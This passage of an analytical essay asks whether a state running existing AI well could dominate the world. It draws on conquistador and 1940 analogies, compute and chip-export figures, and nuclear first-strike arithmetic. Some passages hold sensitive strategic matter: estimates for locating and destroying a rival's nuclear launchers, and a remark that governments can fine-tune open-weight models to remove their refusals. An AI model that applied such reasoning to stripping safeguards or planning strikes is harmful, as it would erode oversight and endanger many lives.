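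In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces could do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books. In one of them, he found that Cortés had controlled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease also struck Cortés's allies. He estimated that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%. By that estimate, the epidemic could still have decided the outcome.

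Historians disagree about how bad the early epidemics were. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) describes a revisionist article by Francis Brooks, who concluded that the Mexican epidemic of 1520 was mild, like those in Europe at the time. Many historians believe that smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac shortly before Pizarro invaded Peru, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions this.

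Researchers have since found the first direct evidence of smallpox in the Inca realm, according to *Telltale DNA*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. The bones of 2 of 13 people from a cemetery in northern Chile contained the virus's DNA. Material from the site dates from between 1320 and 1680, so the finding doesn't establish that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did.

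Huayna Capac and his eldest son seem to have died of the same disease. Their deaths left the succession open, which led to a civil war, while several conquered provinces rebelled. Pizarro then allied with Atahualpa's opponents. Disease may have helped him more by dividing the Incas than by reducing their numbers. He would have had far fewer allies without that division, so Kokotajlo's caveat still seems right for Peru.

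Kokotajlo answers that civil wars and unrest are common, so an attacker won't have to wait long for a divided enemy. That is true of individual countries, but a state's major rivals are unlikely to all be divided at once.

### Allies, ships and failed expeditions

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies when he began his final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of his army. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Without their allies, the Spaniards would have been outnumbered at least 80 to 1, but with them they may have had the larger army.

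The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat.

Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of the conquistadors' skill, but the local leaders were also using Cortés. Dyck's (2024) review of eight recent histories, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, describes how groups such as the Tlaxcaltecs joined the Spaniards to pursue their own political goals. One of the historians, Stefan Rinke, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Spaniards were a useful addition to one side of that war and took over afterwards.

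The allies misjudged what the Spaniards would do with their victory. Carballo explains that a Mesoamerican empire normally taxed the cities it defeated but let them run their own affairs, so local leaders had reason to expect much the same from Spain. A modern state would find it harder to surprise its allies this way. If it openly aimed to dominate the world, they would expect it to turn on them eventually.

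Kokotajlo also had a rather old-fashioned picture of the conquest, because he relied partly on William Prescott's histories from the 1840s. Dyck describes how recent historians have rejected Prescott's focus on a few daring Europeans and pay more attention to the local people who fought, carried supplies and translated.

Technology may have mattered more than Kokotajlo allows. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the technological gap was the crux of the conquest, and that the Mexicans recognised it almost immediately. She includes ships, navigation tools and printing presses in that gap, as well as weapons. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, an island city, the Spaniards used 13 locally built boats to control the surrounding lake. Afonso also depended heavily on ships and chose targets he could reach by sea.

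Not every historian goes as far as Townsend. Dyck reports that R. Alan Covey plays down the role of both technology and disease in the conquest of Peru, where Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But if Townsend is right, the conquistadors are a poor model for a state whose rivals have similar AI, because the Aztecs had no horses, steel or ocean-going ships.

Another risk is looking only at the winners. Kokotajlo says he didn't pick his cases to fit the theory. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and then found Afonso. That is a fair test, but it doesn't show how many similar expeditions failed. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had few failures.

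Quite a few European ventures of this period failed. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. He lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes, then found that another Spaniard had got there first. Dyck describes the Welsers, German bankers who governed Venezuela for less than thirty years. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso de Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. In 1521 and 1522, Chinese fleets drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Canton.

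This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are "occasionally possible". But the commanders who failed had much the same equipment as those who succeeded, and several had plenty of experience. Such attempts probably don't work very often, which would matter to a government considering a bid for world domination.

### France in 1940

Germany's defeat of France is a cleaner test of skill because the two sides had similar weapons. The military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks when the campaign began in May 1940, against about 4,200 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones. About 60% of the German tanks were light models, and many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. But Germany had an advantage in the air, with more modern aircraft ready near the front.

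Germany used its tanks much better than France did in 1940. The Germans grouped theirs in ten armoured divisions, gave each division its own infantry and artillery, and used radio to coordinate them. The French had spread many of their tanks among the infantry, and most French tanks had no radio. Seven of the German armoured divisions attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest where French commanders didn't expect a fast assault, while the best Allied mobile forces advanced into Belgium further north. The Germans crossed the river Meuse on 13 May, reached the English Channel a week later and cut those forces off. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

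A simple model devised by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester during the First World War shows how much concentration can matter. If two forces of equal quality can all fire at each other, the strength of each is proportional to the square of its numbers. A force of A tanks that fights B tanks to the finish and wins has

√(A² − B²)

tanks left. If 2,400 tanks fought 4,200 all at once, they would lose and leave the enemy with about 3,450. But if they caught the same enemy in four separate groups of 1,050, they would beat all four in turn and have about 1,160 left. The campaign was much messier than this, but the model illustrates how a smaller force can win with no better equipment if its enemy is badly organised.

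The Germans also seem to have used information better. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May argues that they tested their plan in war games, in which an intelligence officer who had studied the French played their side and had it react slowly. French intelligence officers had noticed signs of an attack through the Ardennes but had little influence on the people planning operations. Of all these cases, this is the closest to a state winning through better coordination and judgement.

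Even here, skill was only part of the explanation, and the same plan might well have failed on another occasion. German columns got stuck in enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes, where Allied bombers might have wrecked them. Frieser also argues that Germany had no settled doctrine of lightning war, and that commanders improvised much of what later looked like one.

Germany had defeated France, which had one of the world's strongest armies, in six weeks, but it couldn't force Britain to surrender. By the end of 1941 it was also at war with the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1942 the Soviet Union alone built about four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany did. The Red Army became very good at massed armoured attacks, and in the summer of 1944 it destroyed a German army group in Belarus. Germany surrendered less than five years after the French armistice.

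### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a different kind of lead during its nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949. It could destroy a city with a single aircraft, and no rival could do the same. Stalin still tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Historians usually attribute America's failure to dominate to some combination of a small stockpile of bombs, Soviet conventional strength and political restraint.

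The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. According to declassified American figures, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Crews had to assemble the early bombs by hand before each mission, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. The 13 bombs available in 1947 could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but they would hardly have been enough to conquer a country that large.

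The Soviet army would have remained dangerous even after a much larger attack. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But they didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The United States acquired 133 bombs only around the time its nuclear monopoly ended.

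Politics also restrained the United States. President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again, and the country cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. A few prominent people called for a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea.

Under Bostrom's definition, restraint doesn't count against a decisive strategic advantage, but the shortage of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army do. However, a government bent on domination might have built bombs faster and kept a larger army, so restraint probably contributed to the shortage. The United States probably never had a decisive advantage during those years, though it might have been able to create one.

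American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, with help from spies inside the American programme. Even a government willing to exploit the monopoly would have planned on about four more years.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source of the advantage | Could rivals copy it in time? | Decisive in Bostrom's sense? |
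|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Local allies, horses, steel, boats and experience, with some help from smallpox | No, though the Aztecs adapted their tactics | No, the victory was regional |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Capture of the emperor, a civil war, horses, steel and Cortés's example | Only partly, and too late | No, and Inca resistance lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1515 | Better ships, naval experience and local allies | Not in time to save the ports, but European rivals later took several of them | No, he controlled ports and sea routes |
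| Germany against France, 1940 | Concentrated tanks, radio, surprise and a good understanding of French commanders | France could not, but the larger coalition did within about four years | No, Germany lost the war |
| The United States, 1945–1949 | Sole possession of atomic bombs | Yes, the Soviet Union did in four years | Probably not |

In the first four cases, skill helped a force win a campaign that people might have expected it to lose based on a simple count of soldiers or weapons. This supports the idea that more skilled users can achieve far more with existing technology. But none of the winners came close to dominating the world, and they gained the most against opponents who were divided, surprised or slow to adapt.

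Rivals who know about a threat in advance can do much better. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, one participant pointed to Japan, which faced much stronger Western navies in the 1850s. Japanese leaders knew how badly China had fared against Britain in the First Opium War. Japan gave way on trade, reorganised its government and armed forces, and defeated Russia in 1905. Modern governments are closer to Japan's position than to Atahualpa's, since they watch each other's wars closely and can study an attacker's methods.

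However, states don't always adapt in time to methods they have seen a rival use. The French saw German tanks help overrun Poland in September 1939 and had eight months to prepare, but they didn't adapt in time. A well-run state with existing AI might find a rival that was just as slow. To dominate the world, it would need every other major power to be that slow too, including those that an ocean or a vast territory would give more time to adapt.

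## Limits set by compute, data and access to models

A state that wants to use existing AI throughout its government needs chips to run the models, records for them to use, and permission from the models' owners. If it lacks any of these, better institutions won't help it much, just as Afonso de Albuquerque could not have used his skill in the Indian Ocean without ships. The second premise will then be false for that state.

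The market for computing power offers some of the best support for this objection. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It thought a shortage was likely soon, especially for agents, which read long documents and work through many steps. If badly run organisations were the main obstacle, chips would probably stand idle while managers decided how to use them.

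Much of that demand comes from software engineers and search engines, and ministries that haven't asked for AI aren't short of chips. But the argument is about a government that has reformed itself and wants AI everywhere, and that government would face the shortage as soon as its reforms succeeded.

### Why a finished model still needs chips

Developers train a model once, but the model has to do new calculations for every token it writes. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips first process the user's whole request, which is mostly arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must reread about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, along with saved results from processing the text so far.

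Users can share most of that reading. In Epoch AI's idealised version, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack takes about 0.87 seconds to answer one person and about 1.3 seconds to answer 870 people at once. Each answer therefore costs far less on a busy rack than on a quiet one. This is a problem for governments, which often keep secret work on separate machines. An intelligence office with its own rack and 20 analysts using it at once would get only about 3% of the rack's full output.

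Long files also take more computing time, because the chips must process more text at the start and reread more stored intermediate results for each token they generate. The same hardware generates only a fortieth as much text with requests of 128,000 tokens as with requests of 8,000.

### How many agents a state could run

A simple formula gives the number of agents a state could run at once:

N = G × u × r / a

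A state can run G × u × r / a AI agents, where G is the number of chips, u is the share of the time they are in use, r is the number of tokens each chip generates per second, and a is the number of tokens each agent needs per second. For example, a state with 100,000 chips in use half the time could run a million agents if each chip generated 1,000 tokens per second and each agent needed 50.

Published estimates can replace most of these figures. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, and calculates that the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for requests of 25,000, and 500 million for requests of 128,000. That makes r about 5,900, 1,800 or 150 tokens a second per chip. For u, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog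 post, assumes 50%, because cloud services keep spare capacity for busy hours. With these figures, 100,000 Blackwell chips could run about 8.4 million agents on 8,000-token requests, but only about 210,000 on 128,000-token requests.

The values of r and a also depend on each other. Operators get the most out of each chip by serving many users at once, but each user then gets slower answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. A state could therefore run more agents on the same chips if each agent ran more slowly.

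Countries use different chips, so researchers compare their computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines one H100-equivalent as the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The table applies those shares to the world total and adds a hypothetical country with 1%.

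| Country | H100-equivalents | Agents, 8,000-token requests | Agents, 25,000-token requests | Agents, 128,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.3 million | 510 million | 150 million | 13 million |
| China | 1.7 million | 71 million | 21 million | 1.8 million |
| Country with 1% | 171,000 | 7.1 million | 2.1 million | 180,000 |

These estimates are generous because they assume that a country uses all its AI chips for agents, that its older chips perform as well for their size as Blackwells, and that a model like Kimi K2.6 is good enough. But the total of 17.1 million leaves out the large amount of compute the world has added since. The ratio of about seven to one between the United States and China is probably more reliable than any of the counts.

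One AI agent also does not necessarily do the work of one person. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. An agent writing 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million a day. It would therefore do roughly 0.4 to 4 days of human work each day, and only on tasks it can do. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems can stay between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per workday. At 30 million tokens per workday, the same agent would need about ten days to do one day of human work.

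Published estimates of the number of AI workers differ. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million in 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. 01.me estimated 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. The 01.me estimate assumes 100 tokens a second per worker, and one of its methods starts from what customers pay rather than what the chips could do.

Still, in the table, a million agents working on long files would take about 8% of American capacity and 56% of China's, and the country with 1% would need more than five times the chips it has. If the agents handled short requests, such as simple benefit claims, that country would need about 14% of its chips. A shortage of compute is therefore a weak explanation for why the American government gets so little from AI, but a strong one for a smaller state that wants agents to do long and complicated work.

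### Chips, export controls and Chinese output

Other estimates of China's share are slightly higher. Epoch AI put it at 15% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, with about three-quarters in the United States and very small shares in Germany, Japan and France. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites 11%, measured by electrical power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

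Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute. Some of the evidence comes from journalists who saw sales contracts or photographs of the chips. Even so, China's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are about as many as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

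A government can't necessarily use the chips on its territory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people often use AI supercomputers remotely. Epoch AI finds that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. The US government owns very little of the American total, so it would have to rent the chips or take them.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, and for similar products. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, officials began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*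 (2026), by 11 May officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested for companies with Chinese ties. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so if every approved chip had been delivered, those companies would have gained about half as much compute as China already had.

Far fewer H200 chips reached mainland China, partly because Beijing also limits imports to encourage Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, but did not publicly explain why.

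China's shortage is therefore partly its own choice. Those 600,000 chips would increase its compute by about a third. Beijing may be right that buying them would hold back its own chip industry, but a government that wanted the most from existing AI this year would allow the imports.

Chinese firms can get around US controls by renting advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres instead of importing them, and Washington is also trying to close this loophole. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, an interim rule announced in November requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

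China can't make up the difference with domestic chips for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's output that year to equal 23 million H100s. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if its most advanced factories made nothing else, but processors are of limited use without suitable memory. Epoch AI says Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million imported H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

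The difference per chip is smaller for running models than these totals suggest. How quickly a model writes an answer depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory. Huawei's best new chip is almost seven times slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's B300, but it reads memory at half the B300's speed and may cost half as much. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of the new chips in 2026.

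The American chip supply is also vulnerable, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan could cut off new deliveries to both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions as the United States.

### Electricity

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI notes that a data centre usually draws about twice the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other overheads. If the estimate covers only the chips, the total, including overheads, is nearer 20 gigawatts.

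At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power for them, or 1.1 kilowatts each. A million agents working on long files would need some 960,000 H100-equivalents, which at that rate would use about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A million agents handling short requests would need only about 26 megawatts.

Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Running a million agents on long files would take about twelve such sites, costing around $76 billion and drawing 2 gigawatts. Beijing and the provinces seem willing to pay for some of this. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* mentions reports that several provinces subsidise up to half the electricity costs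 of large data centres that use domestic chips.

Coordination can ease limits on electricity more than any other physical limit. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI power as depending on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which take different lengths of time to expand. A country may get plenty of chips but be unable to power or cool them. A well-coordinated government can approve the power lines while the chips are still on order. If the energy and technology ministries don't talk to each other, large amounts of hardware may sit unused.

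Clancy and Naugle also point out that an enemy can attack any of these resources, citing Iran's drone attacks on data centres. A state that moved its whole administration onto a dozen large sites would get better use out of each chip but would be easier to paralyse.

### Records that public models lack

General-purpose models learn mainly from public text, but armies and tax offices keep much of what they know private. For example, a navy that wants a model to recognise incoming missiles needs classified descriptions of enemy missiles, radar recordings with each echo labelled, and examples of real attacks.

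The classified descriptions already exist, but several agencies hold them on separate networks under different rules. A government can order the agencies to share them, give the engineers security clearance, and put the model on a secure network. A well-run state might solve most of this coordination problem within months, but a single spy could then steal much more.

Labelled recordings take longer to obtain. If a navy hasn't been saving its radar data, an order to save it helps only from then on. The navy also needs people who can tell a missile from a flock of birds to label the data, and the best of them are usually at sea. Ukraine quickly gathered an enormous archive of drone video, but it had thousands of crews flying in combat.

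Recordings of real attacks are the hardest data to get. Suppose the navy has recordings of 12 attacks, and the model recognises every one. A model that missed 22% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.78¹² is 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the navy would need recordings of about 300 attacks, and the model would have to recognise them all. A state cannot collect that many in peacetime, however well coordinated it is. Exercises and simulations help, but they can include only the tactics their designers thought of, and an enemy will look for others.

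Civilian offices have a less obvious version of the problem. A tax office can find out whether a return was honest only by auditing it, and inspectors mostly audit returns that look suspicious. A model trained on those audits learns the inspectors' habits and may miss every kind of fraud they have never suspected. The office can fix this by auditing a few thousand returns at random, if it is willing to burden many honest taxpayers. But it can't find out how people will cheat on a new tax until the tax is in force.

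Missing data also makes the shortage of chips worse. A model that hasn't learned a ministry's records must read the relevant file with each request, and long requests can reduce the number of agents each chip can run by a factor of 40. Fine-tuning can build some of that knowledge into the model, but the ministry needs either the model owner's cooperation or its own copy of the parameters.

### Private control of the strongest models

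A few private companies own the strongest models. They decide who may use them and for what, and they can turn off features or withdraw a model.

The American government ran into limits on its use of AI models in its dispute with Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on keeping certain limits in its contract. In March 2026, Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

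In August a judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes government evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during a live operation could lead to deaths, even though Anthropic meant no harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*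 explains that the majority thought Claude's training could limit military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A government that seized a copy of the model would therefore still have to deal with its trained refusals.

The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, although an official had credited Claude with a fivefold increase in the number of targets processed during the Iran campaign. It could turn to other American suppliers, but it had to replace a tool that its operators already knew how to use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now treat other domestic suppliers the same way if their restrictions conflict with its needs.

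This was partly a failure of coordination. A government that had agreed in advance which uses it needed might have found a supplier willing to allow them, or accepted the company's limits and kept the model. A more coercive government could have forced the company to comply, but the company's engineers might then have left.

Companies can also sell a model without its most dangerous abilities. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access. For now, a foreign cyber agency can't buy the full version, however well organised it is. A government that OpenAI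 trusts may have a better chance of getting access.

### Cheaper tokens, commandeered chips and open models

A defender of the second premise can reply that most of these obstacles are shrinking or that a determined state can get around them. The price of using AI has fallen fast. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

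Not all of that progress would continue if AI stayed at its present level, because much of it came from new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones. Engineers could still shrink today's best models without making them more capable, but strictly speaking the results would not be existing systems. Better hardware is a safer basis for the argument because it makes even an unchanged model cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a country that kept its 1% share could go from running 180,000 agents on long files to about 820,000 in a year.

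Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps outpacing supply, the price of access to the best models will rise even as costs fall, and ordinary users will switch to smaller models.

A great power could afford to run a million AI agents if it found a seller with enough capacity. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At those prices, a million agents each writing 35 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $66 billion a year with Claude or $13 billion with Kimi, though the total would vary a lot with how much the agents read.

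A state could also commandeer chips. The five leading American AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which leaves about 11 million held by others. Epoch AI confirms that most AI compute probably lies outside the top laboratories. Google and Meta use some of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and a government could redirect those chips in an emergency. Taking them would disrupt the firms and their customers, and other governments would notice. A government can seize only the chips within its reach, so this option is far more useful to the United States than to any other state.

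Open-weight models are the best solution to the problem of access. Once a government has downloaded one, no company can withdraw or change it. Officials can run it on a secret network, and engineers can fine-tune it on classified records and train away many of its refusals. These models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but that may not matter much for sorting claims or summarising reports. Open-weight models do little to relieve the shortage of chips, however. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, and the country with 1% of the world's compute could still use it to run only 180,000 agents on long files.

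## Whether the advantage could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

Suppose a state's ministries work together, its leaders hear bad news early, and it has enough chips to run the best existing models wherever they help. The fourth premise is that this state could then dominate the world. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so even if the state is one of them, it would have to overcome eight others that could answer an attack by destroying its cities.

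A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed whether AI could take this capability away. They described three ways to do it: destroy the rival's weapons before it can fire them, cut off the orders to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

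An attacker would probably have to do all three at once and very quickly. Many nuclear powers plan to launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles, as Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. A land-based missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the rival could fire at any point during the flight.

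### The arithmetic of a first strike

If a rival has 200 warheads that it can deliver and an attacker destroys 95% of them, 10 are left. If missile defence then has a 90% chance of stopping each one, one still gets through on average. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

In general, the expected number of warheads that arrive is

L = W × (1 − d) × (1 − m)

where W is the number the rival started with, d is the share destroyed before launch, and m is the share of the rest that missile defence stops. To get L down to 0.01, which means at most a 1% chance that any warhead arrives, an attacker with the same missile defence would have to destroy 99.95% of the 200 warheads on the ground or at sea. Going from 50% to 95% would be an astonishing military achievement, and it would still leave the attacker a long way short.

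Plans with the same average number of surviving warheads can also carry very different risks. If the attacker has a separate 95% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, an average of ten survive, and the attacker will almost certainly miss several. If the whole plan instead depends on one piece of malicious software with a 95% chance of disabling every launcher, the average is still ten, but there is a 95% chance that no warheads survive and a 5% chance that all 200 do. Leaders may find the second plan more tempting, even though it carries a 5% risk of full retaliation.

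Real arsenals fall somewhere in between, because warheads are deployed in groups. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found all but one submarine might still fail completely.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and engineers have made them so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker could use AI to combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of the sea's surface. Existing AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but it has no data to analyze in stretches of ocean without sensors.

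Covering the ocean with sensors to track missile submarines would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which can't stay out for long. The rival could sabotage any that came near its waters, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

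The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviets were also slow to adapt. A well-run state could therefore keep a lead over a complacent rival for years, as the argument about existing AI supposes. But even with this lead, the United States could never have destroyed all the Soviet weapons in one strike.

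Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. Finding these is a better job for existing AI, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck that can drive in any direction at speed v. After a time t, it could be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

If analysts take 30 minutes to spot a truck that travels at 40 km/h, and a missile takes another 10 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If AI spots it in 3 minutes, the area shrinks to about 240. That could reduce the number of warheads needed for each truck from a great many to only a few. Even if AI spotted the truck instantly, the area would still be about 140 square kilometres, because the truck could keep moving during the missile's flight.

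The rival has easy ways to respond. If its trucks drive at 60 km/h, the area grows from 240 square kilometres to 530. It can also hang netting over roads, move at night, or build decoys. A model that recognised 99% of real launchers would miss one in a hundred on average, and the rival would be working hard to disguise its launchers.

Some people expect the seekers to win anyway. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, thinks hiding will become far more difficult, "if not impossible", as sensors spread (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, 2026). Geist and Blumenthal took the opposite view in their War on the Rocks commentary *Military Deception* (2019), arguing that technologies of misdirection were winning. They explain that an army that wants to see everything must combine reports from many sensors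 to track many targets, and that most of those reports will be irrelevant, noisy or false.

Computer scientists class this problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case of it quickly. In practice, people often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. Such answers could be enough for an army hunting tanks, but not for one hunting nuclear launchers, because the rival chooses where to hide the launchers and even a nearly complete list would leave some able to fire.

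China's army already trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras and radar, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). China doesn't need better models than the United States to do this.

One reason to take existing AI more seriously here is that a rival might not notice an intelligence agency getting much better at reading data it already had, whereas it would notice someone filling the sea with sensors. Winter-Levy thinks this could open a larger window for an attack. This is perhaps the best opportunity for a state whose main advantage is good organisation, although its rival may already have decoys and netting in place.

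### Disrupting command and intercepting missiles

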